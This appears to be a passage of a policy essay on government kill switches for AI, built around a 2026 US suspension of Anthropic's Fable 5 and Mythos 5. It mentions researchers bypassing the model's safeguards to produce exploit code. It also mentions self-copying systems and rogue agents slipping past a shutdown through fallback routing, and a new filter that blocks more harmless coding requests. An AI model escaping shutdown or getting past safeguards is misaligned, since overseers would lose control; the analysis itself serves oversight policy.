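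In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) compares his bill's requirement to the off switches on factory machines, subways and jet skis, and to the government's power to recall dangerous cars and toys. The comparison works for a model that a company hosts. It also shows that imperfect protection can be useful, since a recall helps even if some owners never return their cars. But the comparison fails for a system that can copy itself because, unlike an unreturned car, any copy left running can make more copies.

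Hobbhahn's doubt about a guarantee therefore doesn't justify rejecting a switch, but it is a good reason not to rely on one when deciding how powerful a model to build. A more serious objection to leaving the switch with companies is that they may not use it. Vermeer says companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even where it would be trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts their business and helps their competitors. A government would not lose customers by ordering a shutdown, but it could order one for the wrong reasons.

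## What a mistaken or abusive shutdown would cost

An official with the power to shut down an AI system might stop one that should have kept running, or might use the power to punish a company or help its rivals. The closest real case is the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which some critics called an overreaction and others attributed to a grudge.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

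Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including the company's foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and by 9.59 pm all requests to either model returned an error message that pointed to an earlier model, Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

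The Commerce Department can send a letter telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in this one: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

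Lawyers doubt that these grounds cover a chatbot's customers. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, they get an answer, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's export office advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the office authority over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat the exchange with a user as a release of the model's technology. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible, especially for the weights, though he wrote it before the letter became public.

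The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic says that Amazon researchers got the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's less capable Haiku 4.5. If so, the order removed very little danger, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Commerce officials gave few details of their own assessment.

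On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

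Some of the harm outlasted the suspension. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the method Amazon found, but the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

People who defend computer networks complained most about the order, which was meant to keep a hacking tool from America's adversaries. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that defenders would no longer be able to use the tool to find flaws before attackers did. Parts of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, also lost access, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

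The suspension probably did less damage than a later one would have. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. But Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few of those people can have come to depend on it. A hospital that had used a model to run its bookings for a year would find it much harder to lose.

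The June order took two models off the world market within hours, but it does not show that an order would stop a runaway system. Neither model had escaped or attacked anyone, and Anthropic's engineers were in control throughout. The order might even have hindered a repair, since it applied to foreign employees who, as Rozenshtein points out, might be needed to fix the safeguards.

### Dependence and fallback

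A shutdown does most harm where a model does essential work that can't quickly be done another way. The evidence for such dependence is patchy. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported in May that a handful of the largest American banks were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their systems and passing warnings on to smaller banks. Losing the model would delay repairs, but customers could still make payments. Organisations that run critical infrastructure were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5, and they too used it mainly to defend their systems.

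It is less clear how many hospitals or power companies use a frontier model for urgent work. Officials would need to know this before an emergency. A ministry could ask essential services to report which models they use, what they use them for, and how long they could manage without them.

When Amazon's cloud service broke down in October 2025, users reported problems at several American financial companies, including Navy Federal, Truist and Chime, according to American Banker's *Navy Federal, Truist, Chime among victims of AWS outage*. The outage was accidental and unrelated to dangerous AI, but an order to stop a popular model could affect as many businesses at once.

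Fable 5's users had an easy fallback because the order named only two models and Anthropic's others kept running. If an order covered everything a developer ran, customers would have to move to a rival. They would need a contract with that rival and software they had tested on both models, and the rival would need spare chips. Suppose three developers each serve a third of the market and run at 80 per cent of capacity. If one stops, the other two can absorb only half its work, and one request in six across the market goes unanswered. Hospitals could rely on the remaining developers only if those developers had agreed to serve them first. Some work also needs a fallback without any AI, such as a paper list of patients that staff have practised using.

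A fallback can also keep a rogue agent running after a shutdown. If software automatically sends a hospital's requests to a second model when the first stops, the software that runs the agent can do the same. Developers would therefore have to tell each other which accounts to refuse as they took on one another's customers.

### What a false alarm does to the decision

Officials will often have to act before they know whether a danger is real. In a hypothetical example, a real emergency occurs in 1 per cent of months. A warning system detects 95 per cent of emergencies but also gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of ordinary months. Over 10,000 months, it would detect 95 of the 100 emergencies and give 198 false alarms in the 9,900 ordinary months. Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about one in three, would be real.

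One model would trigger a false alarm about once every four years. If officials watched 20 models with the same error rate, they would face almost five false alarms a year. After a few of these, they might dismiss a real alarm.

How they should respond to an alarm depends on the costs. Suppose an emergency would cause $1 billion of damage if nobody acted. A full shutdown would prevent all of it but cost $200 million. Partial measures, such as cutting off suspicious accounts and disabling the model's programming functions, would cost $40 million and prevent 60 per cent of the damage.

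| Response to an alarm | Cost if the alarm is false ($ million) | Cost if it is real ($ million) | Average cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 324 |
| Partial measures | 40 | 440 | 170 |
| Full shutdown | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If officials could only do nothing or shut the model down, they should shut it down at every alarm, even though two shutdowns in three would be mistakes. If partial measures are available, they are a better first step. A full shutdown is then best only if the chance of a real emergency is above 40 per cent, and doing nothing is best if the chance is below about 7 per cent.

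Partial measures also give officials time to check the alarm. Suppose independent experts need a day to examine it and are right nine times in ten. If they confirm the alarm, the chance that the emergency is real rises to 81 per cent, and officials should shut the model down. If they reject it, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and officials should lift the restrictions.

If half the damage came on the first day, doing nothing that day would cost $162 million on average. Partial measures would cost at most $40 million and avoid about $97 million of that loss. Waiting could cost far more if the system copied itself onto other people's machines during that day. If an emergency would cost $2 billion instead of $1 billion, an immediate full shutdown would be the cheapest response, even though the alarm would probably be false.

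A lawyer's case for the June order follows similar reasoning. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the view that the cautious course is to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. This is a sensible rule for the first hours of a scare, but a poor defence of a suspension that lasted 19 days. Anthropic argued on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and a few days of testing should have been enough to check that.

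Some banks are already considering partial shutdowns of their own services. Masahiko Kato, chair of the Japanese Bankers Association, said that banks might suspend services such as cash machines to protect customers' money from AI-enabled attacks, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks*. This would inconvenience customers, but stopping all payments would harm them much more.

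### Punishing a company or helping its rival

A government might order a shutdown when it knows there is no emergency. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, as Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June controls. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

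There is also evidence that the government was not acting on a grudge. Amazon, whose researchers found the way round the safeguards, is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from damaging it. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. These facts do not establish the government's motives. Congress had never specified when officials may stop a model, so outsiders had no standard for judging the order.

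Peter Swire, an American law professor, told Scientific American that the government's real goal was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. If he is right, officials used a law about foreigners to restrict people it does not cover. They may have been sincerely worried, but another government could use the same method even if it wasn't.

A shutdown could also silence speech. A government that disliked what a popular chatbot was telling voters about its record before an election could claim to have secret evidence that the model was a security risk. In a lawsuit over the June order, a company that used Fable 5 argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", a category that American sanctions law protects from some controls. Ted Lieu's bill would at least require an official to identify an incident, but it defines loss of control so broadly that an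 official looking for a pretext could probably find an example in most large systems.

Even the threat of a shutdown gives a government influence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export office, told a House committee in July that companies now know there are "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the president's June order on AI. The order's review of new models is officially voluntary. Anthropic had a strong reason to cooperate because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the risk of another suspension could have put investors off. The government could use such pressure to get better safety tests or to make a company accept military contracts it had refused.

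A suspension may also benefit competitors, since some of the suspended model's customers will move to theirs. An official might favour a company for personal or political reasons, or a rival might supply the report that starts the panic. Officials could guard against this by running the same test on rival models before singling one out. Anthropic's results suggest that a common test in June would have implicated at least eight other models, and the department would have had to restrict those too or explain why it had not.

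### Power over other countries

Foreign governments and companies had no say in the American decision. European officials were frustrated at depending on Washington. Some European lawmakers called its power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI. *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Australian research institute ASPI, warns that governments will have to treat dependence on AI as a strategic risk if Washington can withdraw a model overnight.

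A government that uses its kill switch too freely may make it less effective. A bank in Madrid that lost access to an American model could replace it with an open-weight model, which nobody can take away. If enough customers did the same, more of the world's AI would run on systems that no government could stop in a real emergency.

### Attacks on the switch

Criminals and hostile states would have good reason to attack the switch. A gang could forge an official's order and turn off a power company's security tools an hour before breaking in. Even without access to the switch, it could stage an incident that looked like a loss of control, wait for officials to respond with a shutdown, and attack while the defenders were without their usual model.

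Developers could confirm each order by calling the officials back on a separate line, which would take a few minutes. Governments could also keep the controls for different companies separate, so that one stolen password could not stop every model, but officials would then have to contact each developer in turn in a worldwide emergency. Staged incidents are harder to guard against, because the order would come from real officials. Partial measures also help with these, since they leave defenders with more of their tools while experts investigate.

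### Safeguards and their price in speed

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that makes the process "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". The June order had few such protections. Lutnick signed it, and Kessler said it needed no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The table matches the main dangers with possible safeguards. Its times are rough estimates that assume officials have prepared.

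| Danger | Safeguard | Price in speed |
|---|---|---|
| One official acts rashly or for personal reasons | Consent from several officials | Minutes to hours, or longer if one cannot be reached |
| Officials punish a company or its speech | Published triggers that apply to every developer | None on the day, but an unforeseen danger may fit no trigger |
| A false alarm, or a report from a rival | Independent technical advice | Hours to a day, unless partial measures start first |
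| An order outlasts the emergency | A time limit | None at first, but officials must prepare a renewal during the emergency |
| Officials exceed the law | Court review after the order takes effect | None at first |
| Someone forges an order | Confirmation on a separate line | Minutes |

Requiring more officials to agree prevents more needless shutdowns but also blocks more necessary ones. Suppose each official judges wrongly 10 per cent of the time, whether the shutdown is needless or necessary. If three officials judge independently and all must agree, they order only 0.1 per cent of needless shutdowns but also only 73 per cent of necessary ones. If two of the three are enough, they order 2.8 per cent of needless shutdowns and 97 per cent of necessary ones. Majority consent is therefore much better than unanimity when delay is dangerous. But three officials whom the same president can fire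 at will are not independent, so at least one should be outside the president's control.

A time limit might have been the most useful safeguard in June. If the order had been set to lapse after 72 hours unless renewed in writing, the department would have had to answer Anthropic's technical objections by 15 June. Officials could still have renewed a justified order. For a system that is actively attacking people, the law could keep the shutdown in force while a judge considers the renewal, so that the system does not come back on because officials missed a deadline.

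Courts are slower. The customer sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Lieu's bill sets no deadline for the court to rule on an appeal. A judge with security clearance could hear a company's case within two or three days. Customers should have the right to bring a case too, because a company that needs the government's goodwill may prefer not to sue.

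Published triggers would also help a company defend itself. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started to draft a scale for rating the severity of methods that bypass safeguards. It would measure how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the method allows, how easily someone can use it and how easily others can find it. A method that adds nothing to what other models can do would score low for the attacker's gain. Companies should not be alone in setting the standard by which governments judge them, but measuring the attacker's gain would have addressed the main dispute in June.

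### A national or an international switch

A national authority can act quickly, and the country's courts and voters can restrain it. But it may protect domestic companies or punish its critics, and people abroad can't vote against it. Kenya's government, for example, could not have appealed against the June order even if Kenyan hospitals had depended on Fable 5.

A single president or company would find it harder to use an international body for their own ends, but that body would also be slower to act. If five governments had to agree, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving a necessary shutdown, all five would approve only 59 per cent of the time. Majority voting would improve the odds, but powerful states usually demand a veto, as the United States and China would have under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A state with a veto could block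 the shutdown of its own systems while approving action against others.

If a world body without vetoes could stop every frontier model, it would have more power over AI than any government has now. A country that lost its models to a corrupt or mistaken decision could not turn to a supplier outside the body's reach, and it could appeal to a higher court only if the founders had created one. Attackers who captured this single body could also affect the whole world.

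National authorities and an international body could share responsibility for shutdowns. A national authority could order a short, limited shutdown at once and notify the international body the same day. The body's experts would examine the evidence and publish their findings unless these revealed how to carry out an attack. National authorities would need the body's agreement to keep a model shut down in other countries for more than, say, two weeks, and the body could not start a shutdown itself. This would preserve most of a national authority's speed and give foreign users some protection. But the American government would have to let outsiders review its security decisions, which Trump is unlikely to accept. Governments could still adopt the duty to notify one another, which would barely slow them down and would leave the decisions in their hands.
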